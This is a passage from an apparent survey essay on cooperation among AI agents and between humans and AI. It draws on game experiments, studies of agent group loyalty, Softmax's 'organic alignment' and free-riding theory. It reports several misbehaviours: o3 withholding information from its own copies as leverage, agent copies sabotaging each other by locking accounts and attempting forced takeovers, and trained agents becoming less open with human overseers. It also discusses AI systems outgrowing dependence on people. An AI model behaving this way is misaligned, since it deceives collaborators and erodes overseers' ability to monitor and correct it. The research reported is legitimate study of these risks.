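| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
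| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It could ask and submit almost perfectly when replies were guaranteed, but it did badly whenever its copies had to answer each other. A word search found language about withholding or bargaining in 39% of its private notes, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The search counted every use of "leverage", so it may have caught some innocent notes, but others were explicit. In one, o3 planned to "await replies before sending any information", although it would still have had any information it sent.

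Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, and its notes rarely mentioned withholding. When requests were automated, which should only have saved it work, its output fell by two-thirds. It still answered 77% of requests but submitted only 61% of the tasks it could have completed, down from 95%. The many automatic requests may have distracted it, in which case the test measured more than willingness to help.

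The effects of the remedies also only partly fit the diagnoses. The bonus helped o3 most, as the diagnosis of unwillingness predicts, but GPT-5 mini, also diagnosed as unwilling, gained more from the explicit steps than from the bonus. A third remedy, hiding what the other agents had earned, raised o3-mini's output by 29% and more than doubled GPT-4.1 mini's very low output, perhaps because the agents no longer saw each other as competitors. However, this change also deleted the agents' notes from earlier rounds, so hiding the earnings may not be what raised output.

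More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. The correlation between a model's general ability and its result was only 0.16, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. All eight came out in 2025, and later models may behave differently.

### What a stated goal changes

The bonus was only a line in the prompt and a number in the game, and no agent was trained on it. Yet o3 did far more for the company when it could earn a little imaginary money for itself than when it had only the company's goal. Stating a common goal gives an agent a result to aim for, but it does not supply a method, which the explicit steps added, or remove habits such as treating information as something to trade. Training can change such habits, and after training the agents in *Avalon-M1* helped their teammates much more often.

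Agents that share a goal may also need to do different things to reach it. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked groups of ten agents to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents did not see each other's guesses or know the size of the group, and they then learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. In Riedl's example, the target is 55. Ten guesses of 5 give 50 and ten guesses of 6 give 60, so a group whose members all reason alike will jump back and forth between the two. To reach 55, some agents have to guess higher than others. This is a credit assignment problem, because an agent cannot tell from the feedback whether its own guess should change.

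Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second added a persona with a job and a personality for each agent, and the third also told the agents to think about what the others might do. He then measured how well three agents' current guesses, taken together, predicted the group's next error. Under the first two prompts, the guesses predicted almost nothing about the error, which suggests that the agents were not settling into any joint pattern. Under the third, the guesses did predict the error, and the agents also took on more distinct and lasting roles.

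The share of groups that found the number did not differ significantly between the three prompts. The extra instruction clearly changed how GPT-4.1 agents coordinated, but there is only borderline evidence that it helped them succeed. Groups did better when their members' guesses overlapped in what they predicted and also complemented each other, but neither property alone predicted success. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for any claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

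Results with other models were mixed. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded more often with the richer prompts, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept oscillating. Thinking about the other agents could also backfire, as some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about what to guess.

### Rival teams and raiders

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, added a rival to test a theory of human cooperation that Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues published in 2024. According to the theory, meeting the same partners repeatedly and competing with another group are each insufficient to sustain cooperation, but together they make people cooperate within their group, even at a first meeting.

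Six copies of a model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in three kinds of tournament. In the first, agents competed individually, and each played all the others. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. The third was the same, except that agents also played their own teammates. If both players cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. The prompts labeled the choices "action a" and "action b" to avoid hinting at the right answer. The table shows how often agents cooperated over five tournaments of each kind.

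| Model | Everyone for themselves | Only members of the rival team | Rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, all rounds | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3 14B, first rounds | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 reasoning, all rounds | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi-4 reasoning, first rounds | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B, all rounds | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito 14B, first rounds | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 fit the theory, and most of their extra cooperation was with teammates. Cogito did not fit the theory, and it answered questions about the game less accurately than the other two. Tonini and Galke suspect that it understood the game too poorly to play strategically.

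The rivalry may have had little to do with the increase, because the prompt changed along with the tournament. Agents playing for themselves were told to seek the highest personal score, while those in the third tournament were told to seek the highest group and personal score. Cooperating earns the team 6 points instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the teammate defects. An agent that cares about the team's total should therefore always cooperate with a teammate, whether or not a rival team exists. In the human experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef, by contrast, a rival group raised contributions even though contributing paid no better.

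Matches between teammates could account for the overall rise in cooperation, even if agents were no more cooperative towards the other team. In the third tournament, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates. Suppose Phi-4 agents always cooperated with teammates and cooperated with rivals 13% of the time, as they did when they met only rivals. If all matches were equally long, they would cooperate in 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 13% = 48% of rounds, which is more than the 43% observed.

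Higher cooperation in first meetings is also weak evidence that rivalry makes agents kinder to outsiders, because agents did not know who their opponent was in the first round and had a 40% chance of facing a teammate. A cleaner test would remove only the rival team, keeping the team goal and the teammates.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. In one of its five settings, two villages faced a shared enemy, a group of raiders, and had to negotiate an alliance. The village elders had to satisfy their own villagers as well as each other. The other settings included friends choosing a pub and a strike that needed enough workers to join. Twenty-five teams of researchers submitted agents, all built on the small model Gemma 2 9B, and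 the organisers tested them with unfamiliar partners and in new versions of the settings.

The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did clearly better than a standard agent designed to act rationally. Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The raiders gave the villages a reason to cooperate, but forming an alliance against them required both persuasion and negotiation, which the agents struggled with. The contest had no matching version without raiders, so its results don't show how much the threat itself helped.

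### Agents copy the loyalties they see

Agents also need some way to decide who is on their side. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested how 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models do this. In the basic design, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made separate decisions that tested how the group names and the earlier rounds each affected its choices.

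Earlier studies had found that a group name alone makes agents favour their own group. Chen confirmed this, but only when agents could not keep points for themselves. When GPT-4.1 mini had to give away all ten points and had no history with anyone, it gave its own group about 6 more than the other. When it could keep points, the gap shrank to about 2. Ten rounds of shared history then added almost 4 points, but added almost nothing when it had to give everything away. Agents also favoured newcomers who carried their group's name.

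To find out what the agents learned from the history, Chen replaced the real history with scripts. The table shows how many more points agents then gave to their own group than to the other when they could keep points for themselves.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
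| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most agents did what they had seen their group do, even when that meant favouring outsiders. GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in the unscripted games only because its instances split everything evenly from the start, which left them no other behaviour to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism. How an individual had treated the agent could also outweigh group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider.

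Group names may still matter at first, since a small initial preference gives agents something to imitate. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of history disappeared for GPT-4.1 mini but remained under every wording for the nine stronger models.

An attack by a rival group did not reliably make agents favour their own group more. In one script, the rival group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1, with no general trend across the 15 models. Some models already gave everything to their own group, so their favouritism could not rise.

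Many agents left an attacked group when they could. When Chen added a neutral third group and let agents switch groups for 3 of 10 points, every GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra agent in the attacked group left. Across all models, most of the agents that left joined the neutral group. Hardly any agents switched when nobody had attacked them. A common enemy may unite agents less well when they can join another group.

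Betrayal from inside the group did more damage. After two members of an agent's own group targeted it, agents of every model reported less attachment to the group, and most stopped being generous to its innocent members. On 14 of the 15 models, attachment recovered more when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the culprits than after an apology or the return of the points. This fits Chen's explanation that agents respond to what their group does as a whole.

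### A threat written into the prompt

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, studied threats in a virtual town where 25 agents with different personalities lived for three simulated days. The researchers split the agents into two groups and repeatedly added beliefs to their prompts. Some prompts described a realistic threat to safety or resources, with statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B". Others described a symbolic threat to the agents' values and traditions, both kinds of threat, or neither. The researchers used Mistral models because more strictly trained models suppress hostility.

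Realistic and symbolic threats both made agents more hostile, and the estimated effect of realistic threat was about twice as large. Symbolic threat increased hostility almost entirely by making agents prefer their own group, and it added little when realistic threat was already present. Unprogrammed friendly or neutral meetings with the other group predicted less hostility in the following hour.

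The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with hostile replies. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, the replies' average hostility rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Strengthening the patterns associated with threats had a much smaller effect.

These results support the distinction between a threat to both groups and a threat from one of them, since every threat here came from the other group. They are weaker evidence about why a crisis divides groups, because Miao and colleagues found opposite effects for threats to safety and threats to resources, and the town's realistic threats combined the two. The researchers also put the fear directly into the agents' prompts instead of letting them infer the danger from events.

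### Cooperating with a near-copy

Similarity is another reason for agents to treat someone as an ally. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave nine models a similarity score from 0% to 100% before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

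The paper's model of this reasoning explains why the change should come above a certain score. Suppose two players of the original game, with no outside threat, are both contributing, and one considers holding back. If the other is similar enough to make the same switch with probability *b*, the player who holds back gets 0 with probability *b* and 2 otherwise, an average of 2(1 − *b*). Contributing brings 1, so it is the better choice when *b* is above 0.5. This argument is controversial because an agent's choice does not cause its partner's choice, and GPT-5.4 mini tended to reject it for that reason.

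The models' written reasoning suggests self-interest more than loyalty, since it regularly mentioned the agent's own gain and hardly ever the total gain of both players. At high similarity scores, most of the reasoning was that similar agents will choose alike. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score was meaningless because the prompt described it as a comparison of random coin tosses or dice rolls. Anyone who can invent a similarity score could exploit such agents. Similarity scores also had a much weaker effect with more than two players, which limits their use for teams.

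### Teams on larger jobs

Laboratory games do not show whether a common goal makes teams of agents more productive. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared two groups of agents searching for security flaws in software: a team of 45 that could talk on a shared forum, and agents that worked separately. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21.

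Most of that gap comes from differences in token use and search scope rather than from teamwork. The team processed 27 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write, against 6.5 million for the independent agents. It still found more flaws per million tokens, about 10 against 3. But the team could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in the core of each program, and about half the flaws the team found were outside the core. Counting only the core, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. The team's members did build tools and specialise. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so using both methods found many more flaws than either one alone.

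Jobs in which agents depend on each other's work were harder. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Older models proposed hundreds of conflicting changes to the shared code that were never accepted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 regularly worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Naming a chief executive or assigning roles in the prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

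Even agents with nothing to gain from secrecy can fail to pool what they know. In another test, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were split among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%. Human groups often fail in the same way, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

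A final experiment removed the common goal. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other as saboteurs and began sabotaging each other, for example by locking accounts. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a forced takeover or no settlement. The agents had no shared interest even though they were copies of one model. The truces came when agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile.

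### Could the models be repeating what they have read?

Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of many famous experiments on cooperation. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that this can explain behaviour that looks new. In a study by Flint Ashery and colleagues, pairs of agents tried to pick the same name for something, and whole populations came to agree on one. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the models recognised the game and reproduced conventions from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, accept that such contamination is a serious problem but deny that it explains their results.

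The objection applies most strongly to the tournament between rival teams. Tonini and Galke hid the words "cooperate" and "defect" but kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that many texts use for the prisoner's dilemma. A model could easily recognise the game and recall how people are supposed to play it.

The objection that models may only be repeating known findings about people has less force against Chen's experiments. Chen's agents favoured the other group after watching their own group do so, which a model repeating the classic finding that people favour their own group would not do. Several models were also more lenient towards a cheat from their own group than towards one from outside, the reverse of a well-known human pattern. Riedl's guessing game gives similar evidence. Human groups reliably solve it by taking on different roles, but GPT-4.1 agents given only the rules did not develop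 stable, complementary roles.

None of this shows that the behaviour is independent of the training text. Models learn to continue patterns, and a model can continue a log of agents favouring one side without any sense of belonging to a group. The training text also often discusses people's tendency to conform. Chen's reversal shows that the models were not reciting one particular finding, but it does not show where the habit of copying came from.

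This is a serious problem for researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people, because the agents may only repeat what earlier researchers published. It matters less for predicting how agents themselves will behave, since an agent that bargains because it has read about bargaining still withholds information from its teammates. But behaviour learned from familiar games may not carry over to jobs that look different, which is a reason to test agents on the work they will actually do.

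## Do people and AI systems cooperate when they face the same challenge?

Agents that cooperate well with each other tend to do less well with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute rounds of the cooking game Overcooked with trained agents. These mixed teams generally scored lower than all-agent teams, which the researchers attributed to differences in how much the people had played the game before. The researchers also counted collisions between the person and the agent per dish delivered, since a team can reach a decent score while its members keep getting in each other's way.

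The joint score is only one measure of cooperation. Others are whether people trust an agent to do its part and whether they want to play with it again. Experimenters usually measure trust with questionnaires. They measure the desire to play again less often, mostly by asking people which of two partners they preferred.

Most of this research uses Overcooked or the card game Hanabi. Like the agent-only studies of these games, it tests whether people and agents can cooperate, not whether they would choose to if they could lose something by cooperating.

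### A good score with a disliked partner

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play one series of Hanabi games with a learned agent and another with a rule-based agent, which follows handwritten instructions, without telling them which was which. The learned agent's training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners, but the scores with the two agents did not differ reliably. The participants still generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they thought it unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

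This may be because hints are scarce in Hanabi, so a good one usually means more than its literal content. The partner has to work out why the other player chose that hint at that moment. A person who can't follow an agent's reasoning has to guess, and may resent it even if most of the guesses are right. Obvious mistakes matter too. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) cites earlier research in which people gave lower ratings to Hanabi agents that threw away playable cards or lost the team a life.

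*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger follow-up, shows that people did not object to learned agents as such. Its 241 participants each played four games with one agent and four with another, again without knowing what kind of agent each was. They gave some of the highest teamwork ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages agents from developing private codes. The final score predicted people's preferences less well than other properties of the agents, such as how varied their actions were and how well they could team up with other AI agents.

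An agent can win such a comparison and still be a poor substitute for a human partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* reports an experiment in which 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The researchers used this experiment and two others, with 409 people in total, to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems and how much people feel part of a team.

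### Faster kitchens and short acquaintances

In Overcooked, people have more often preferred the partner they score best with. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), 114 people each played 20 rounds with a changing series of agents. After every two rounds, they reported which partner they preferred and how strongly. The agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which had practised with varied partners, scored higher than the others, and people preferred it. Good teamwork may be easier to recognise in Overcooked than in Hanabi because players can see everything their partner does.

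Newer results are more mixed. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested TALENTS, an agent that tries to infer its partner's strategy during the game. Each of 119 people played three four-minute rounds, one with TALENTS and one with each of two rival agents. Teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with either rival. But when people rated their trust in the agents and how fluently the team worked, TALENTS reliably beat only one rival.

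The published statistics imply that the researchers compared scores for about 86 people but ratings for only about 64, so they could have missed a small advantage in trust over the second rival. People were also paid $7 and could earn up to $3 more for good performance, which gave them a reason to cooperate even with an agent they did not much like.

Trust may need more time than these games allow. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a later paper on the same agent, used games of 2,400 steps, while many Overcooked studies use 400 or 600. Longer games reduce the role of luck and give partners a chance to adapt to each other, but even these lasted only four minutes.

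Another approach is to vary the kitchens instead of the partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained a single agent, with only copies of itself as partners, on kitchens from a generator that can produce more than 100 quadrillion layouts. Because the kitchens kept changing, the agent couldn't succeed by memorising one routine. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, and participants rated it above the best existing methods.

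Zhang, Liang and colleagues (November 2026) combined the two approaches in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a group of agents separately across many kitchens, and kept versions from early, middle and late in training so that the group ranged from clumsy to skilled. They then trained a new agent to work with all these partners across many kitchens. At each step, the new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like next, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move.

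The researchers asked 73 people to play 200 steps with each of six agents. The new agent scored highest, and people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. It had never trained in the two kitchens used in the study, while four of the other five agents had trained on each.

Zhang and colleagues could also estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. The agent had evidently learned something about its partner, which would help it adjust to a beginner. But having information about a partner's skill does not imply concern for the partner, since the same information could help an agent exploit them.

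All these experiments measured people's wish to keep working with an agent only weakly, if at all. The researchers fixed the number of rounds in advance, and participants could at most say which agent they preferred. Someone who prefers one agent to another might still rather work alone or with a person, and in a long crisis that choice would matter more than the score in one short game.

### Robots as teammates and as outsiders

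Being on the same team can make people treat machines better than they treat other people. In *Teammates First* (Fraune, Šabanović and Smith, 2017), mixed teams of humans and robots competed in a game, and participants decided how loud a blast of noise the other players would receive. They were gentler with teammates than with opponents, and gentler with humans than with robots. Team membership mattered more than being human, so they treated robot teammates better than human opponents.

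Fraune found the same pattern again in *Our Robots, Our Team* (2020), an experiment with 81 people. People also reacted more similarly to humans and humanlike robots than to humans and machinelike robots.

The second experiment replicated the first, but not independently, because Fraune worked on both. In both, the robots were also teammates against a common opponent, so, as with the Indian cricket leagues, the results can't separate the effect of sharing a goal from the effect of having someone to beat. They do show that people don't always treat the difference between humans and machines as the most important one.

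*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) covers the opposite case, in which robots are the outsiders. It reports six studies with 3,312 people. In one, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human groups other than their own. In others, participants who were reminded of the growing robot workforce became less prejudiced and more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives. In an economic simulation, they also set more equal wages for their own group and others.

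Jackson and colleagues attribute this to what they call panhumanism, the feeling that all people belong to one group. This is the recategorization that Gaertner and Dovidio described, with robots outside the larger group. If this explanation is right, the change that brings people together may also make them less willing to include machines. Sherif's objection to common enemies also applies, since a conflict between people and AI systems could replace the conflicts among people.

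By contrast, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020) that people who worried more about automation tended to view immigrants more negatively. The two papers' results may differ because of what people think the robots threaten. Robots could bring people together by making human differences look small, but when robots take jobs, people are left competing for those that remain. Miao and colleagues found a similar contrast between threats to safety and threats to resources, though no experiment has shown that it explains the conflicting results about robots.

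### Organic alignment

Softmax, a research company led by Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear, has proposed a way to turn mutual dependence into lasting cooperation. The company wants to solve the alignment problem, the challenge of ensuring that AI systems pursue goals compatible with those of people. Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines alignment as sharing fundamental goals. It calls alignment "organic" when individuals who depend on each other adopt the healthy development and flourishing of their whole group as a goal.

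The main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but at a deeper level share the goal of keeping the organism alive and well. Softmax argues that people form families, tribes and organisations in a similar way, and use rituals and stories to hold them together. This goes further than Sherif's theory, because Softmax expects members to want the good of the group for its own sake. At Robbers Cave, the boys pulled the truck because each group wanted lunch, and any friendship was a consequence.

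Softmax plans to start with small groups of agents in simple simulated worlds. Each agent has to find its role while the others are still looking for theirs, so the situation keeps changing. If the agents succeed, the groups will act as larger agents, which will learn to form still larger groups. The company hopes to repeat this until the agents are advanced enough to enter the same kind of relationship with people.

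Shear contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which developers make an AI system obey a person or a set of rules. Softmax objects that this works only as long as the rules or the person in charge are right, and that a smarter subordinate is more likely to be right when they disagree. Control would therefore work worst on powerful systems, where people need it most. Organic alignment is supposed to improve as agents become more intelligent, because they get better at learning what their group needs.

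How persuasive this is depends partly on what AI systems are. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* (2025), Shear and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind debate whether an approach based on control and following instructions is fundamentally flawed, and what would change if advanced AI systems were beings with values of their own. If an AI system is only a tool, it should follow instructions, and nobody needs to form a relationship with it.

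### Cogs vs Clips

Softmax built a set of games called the Alignment League Benchmark to measure how well agents work with others. The first game, Cogs vs Clips, has nearly all the elements of a shared external challenge. *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes agents called Cogs that live on an asteroid and have to gather resources, manage energy and keep their colony supplied while a rogue swarm of tiny robots, the Clips, takes over their facilities. No Cog can do this alone. The Cogs receive a collective score and can communicate only by moving and displaying symbols such as a heart.

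A later version made the game a contest for territory. According to Softmax's *CoGames*, the software package for the benchmark, teams score at every step in proportion to the territory they hold. Miners collect resources, Aligners capture neutral junctions, and Scramblers disrupt the Clips' junctions. There is also a fourth role, the Scout. Aligners need the Miners' resources and can't advance through enemy territory until Scramblers have cleared it.

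The benchmark mixes agents submitted by different developers into random teams and measures how much each one improves its team's score. Its main measure is value over replacement policy, or VORP:

VORP = average team score with the agent − average team score without it

If teams drawn from the other agents score 40 on average, and teams that include the new agent score 46, its VORP is 6. An agent with a negative VORP makes its teams worse. Random teams are a strength of this design because an agent can't do well by relying on conventions that only its training partners know. Relying on such conventions was a common failure in the agent-only experiments.

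PyPI's *cogames* (2026), the package's download page, now carries only a notice that Softmax has retired the package in favour of a new system called Coworld. The final release, from May 2026, contains no working game. The old settings for Cogs vs Clips did not move to Coworld because they depended on infrastructure that no longer exists, so scores from the old and new versions of the game may not be comparable.

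Cogs vs Clips is still one of the 44 games, or "coworlds", that Softmax's *Division standings* lists. Many of the others are competitive. In Cogherence, three to six language-model agents bid against each other for one prize each turn and can make non-binding promises. In Zero Sum, teams of two fight until only one team is left, and then its members have to fight each other. These games lack the simple common interest of the original, but they better test whether agents cooperate when they have a reason not to.

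Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat*, which introduces the current platform, invites people to build players with a coding agent and climb the rankings. The company has also kept writing about alignment. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists an April 2026 essay by Yatharth Agarwal on teaching AI to "supercooperate" and two October 2026 essays by Shear and his colleague David Bloomin. *Origins of Trust* starts from the claim that every plan for alignment ends with AI systems that people trust, and contrasts two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches, including the assumptions and weakest points of each.

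### A score is not a value

Softmax's theory predicts that agents who depend on each other will come to care about their group. Cogs vs Clips can't test that prediction, because every Cog on a team receives the team's score. A Cog that cares only about its own score and a Cog that cares about the colony have the same reason to capture a junction. VORP also combines skill with cooperativeness, so an agent that mines brilliantly but ignores its teammates' needs could improve the team's score more than a mediocre one that always helps.

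Shear gave a partial answer in a June 2025 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025). He distinguished a system's capacity to align with others from whether it actually does so. The benchmark is meant to measure the capacity. Softmax also plans to move from fixed goals to games in which agents have to develop shared goals, and eventually shared values.

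That answer is reasonable for an early benchmark, but the capacity can also be used against teammates. Agents need to infer what their teammates want and make their own intentions clear, and an agent that can do both is better equipped to deceive or exploit them. A more informative experiment would train agents to depend on each other, then change the game so that leaving the group earns a higher reward, and record how long they keep protecting the group. Some persistence would not be surprising, since trained agents keep the habits their rewards created. To show more than habit, the agents would have to protect the group in unfamiliar ways when the old behaviour no longer helped.

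Existing results are only partly encouraging. The *Avalon-M1* agents became more helpful to each other but less open with their human overseers, and many of Chen's agents deserted a group under attack.

### When one side no longer needs the other

A large difference in ability could remove the mutual dependence. In the stag hunt described earlier, both players lose 5 unless both contribute, so each needs the other. Suppose one player becomes powerful enough to avert the loss alone, and the weaker player's contribution no longer benefits the stronger one. The stronger player now gets 2 − 3 = −1 by contributing and −5 by holding back, whatever the weaker player does. The stronger player will therefore still contribute, and the weaker player gets 2 without contributing.

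Whether this is a good outcome for the weaker player depends on the kind of protection. If the stronger player builds a flood barrier, both are safe, but if it builds a boat with one seat, the weaker player cannot bargain for a place because it has no contribution to withhold. People would have the same problem if AI systems could meet their own needs without human labour, money or permission, and human safety would then depend on what the systems valued.

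The forum post *AI Co-operation and AI Alignment* asks why AI systems would keep returning favours once they no longer needed people, or came to see them as a threat. It still suggests that cooperation may be easier to achieve than making AI systems share human goals. The modest aim would be for the systems to see some value in people's continued existence and welfare, and to have no other goal strong enough to outweigh it. The post points out that nuclear powers could destroy Liechtenstein and Nauru, but both survive because nobody is motivated to destroy them.

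These examples show that the strong don't always destroy the weak, but small states live under conditions that may not apply to people and AI. Larger countries trade with them, would face criticism for attacking them, and have citizens who think conquest is wrong. The post acknowledges that humans have a mixed record with weaker groups, which includes slavery and extermination.

Under Softmax's theory, agents could keep cooperating after they stop needing the group if they adopt its flourishing as a goal while they still need it. A parent, for example, doesn't stop caring for a child who can do nothing in return. But the theory then depends entirely on that change of goals happening and lasting, which Cogs vs Clips does not measure. The comparison with the body is also less helpful here, because most cells in a body carry nearly the same genes and can't survive outside it. They never face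 the choice of whether to keep cooperating, as a much more powerful AI system would.

Shear's criticism of control also applies to mutual dependence. As AI systems grow stronger, rules become harder to enforce, and the systems need their human partners less. He could reply that an agent with the right goals needs neither enforcement nor a reason to bargain. Developers who try to build rules or obedience into an AI system's own goals could say the same, so the disagreement is about which kind of training produces goals that last. The example of the body doesn't show that control is unnecessary, since the immune system destroys some cells that grow when they shouldn't.

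### Who belongs to the group?

Even agents that sincerely value their group's flourishing may not count people as members. Softmax plans to bring people in after the agents have learned to align with each other and formed larger, more capable groups. By then, the agents may have settled into roles and ways of communicating that leave little room for newcomers, especially slow ones. At Robbers Cave, each group developed its own leaders and rules within a few days of living apart.

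Softmax has said it will include human participants in the Alignment League Benchmark, and its platform already pairs people with coding agents. Each pair shares a goal and competes with other pairs, much like the situation in which Fraune's participants favoured their own robots. The dependence is rather one-sided, though, because only the person can replace a partner they are unhappy with. The rankings also measure performance, so a successful pair may have formed little or no attachment.

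Researchers could test whether the order in which members join the team affects cooperation. They could let one set of agents learn to cooperate among themselves before people join them, and have another set learn with people on the team from the start. They could then create a conflict between the agents' interests and the people's, and compare how the two sets treat their human partners.

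## Why do agents free-ride when the reward is shared?

A team member who does nothing may have worked out that effort isn't worthwhile, or may never have learned that its effort makes a difference. Economists have mostly studied weak incentives, where each member bears the full burden of its effort but receives only part of the gain. Researchers who train agents more often meet a learning problem, where effort would benefit the agent but its experience doesn't reveal this. Both look like idleness from outside but need different remedies. A larger share of the reward strengthens a weak incentive, while an agent that can't detect the effect of its actions needs clearer feedback.

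### When effort costs more than its share

Suppose a team splits a prize equally, and each member who works adds 10 to the prize at a personal cost of 2. In a team of four, a worker gets back 10/4 = 2.50, which is more than 2, so everyone works whatever the others do. In a team of six, a worker gets back only 10/6 = 1.67, so nobody works, even though each member's work would still create 8 more than it costs. If all six worked, each would end with 60/6 − 2 = 8, but a member who stopped while the others kept working would get 50/6 = 8.33. All six have the same incentive to stop, and if they all do, they end with nothing.

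Agents free-ride because they share the prize but not the effort. If six members also split the burden of each other's effort, one member's work would raise each member's result by (10 − 2)/6 = 1.33, and working would be worthwhile in a team of any size. Training schemes that average everyone's rewards, including deductions for effort, therefore preserve the incentive to work. The partial sharing described earlier falls between sharing only the prize and sharing both. People can rarely split effort this way, because they can't measure a colleague's tiredness or take on part of it.

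### Holmstrom's theorem

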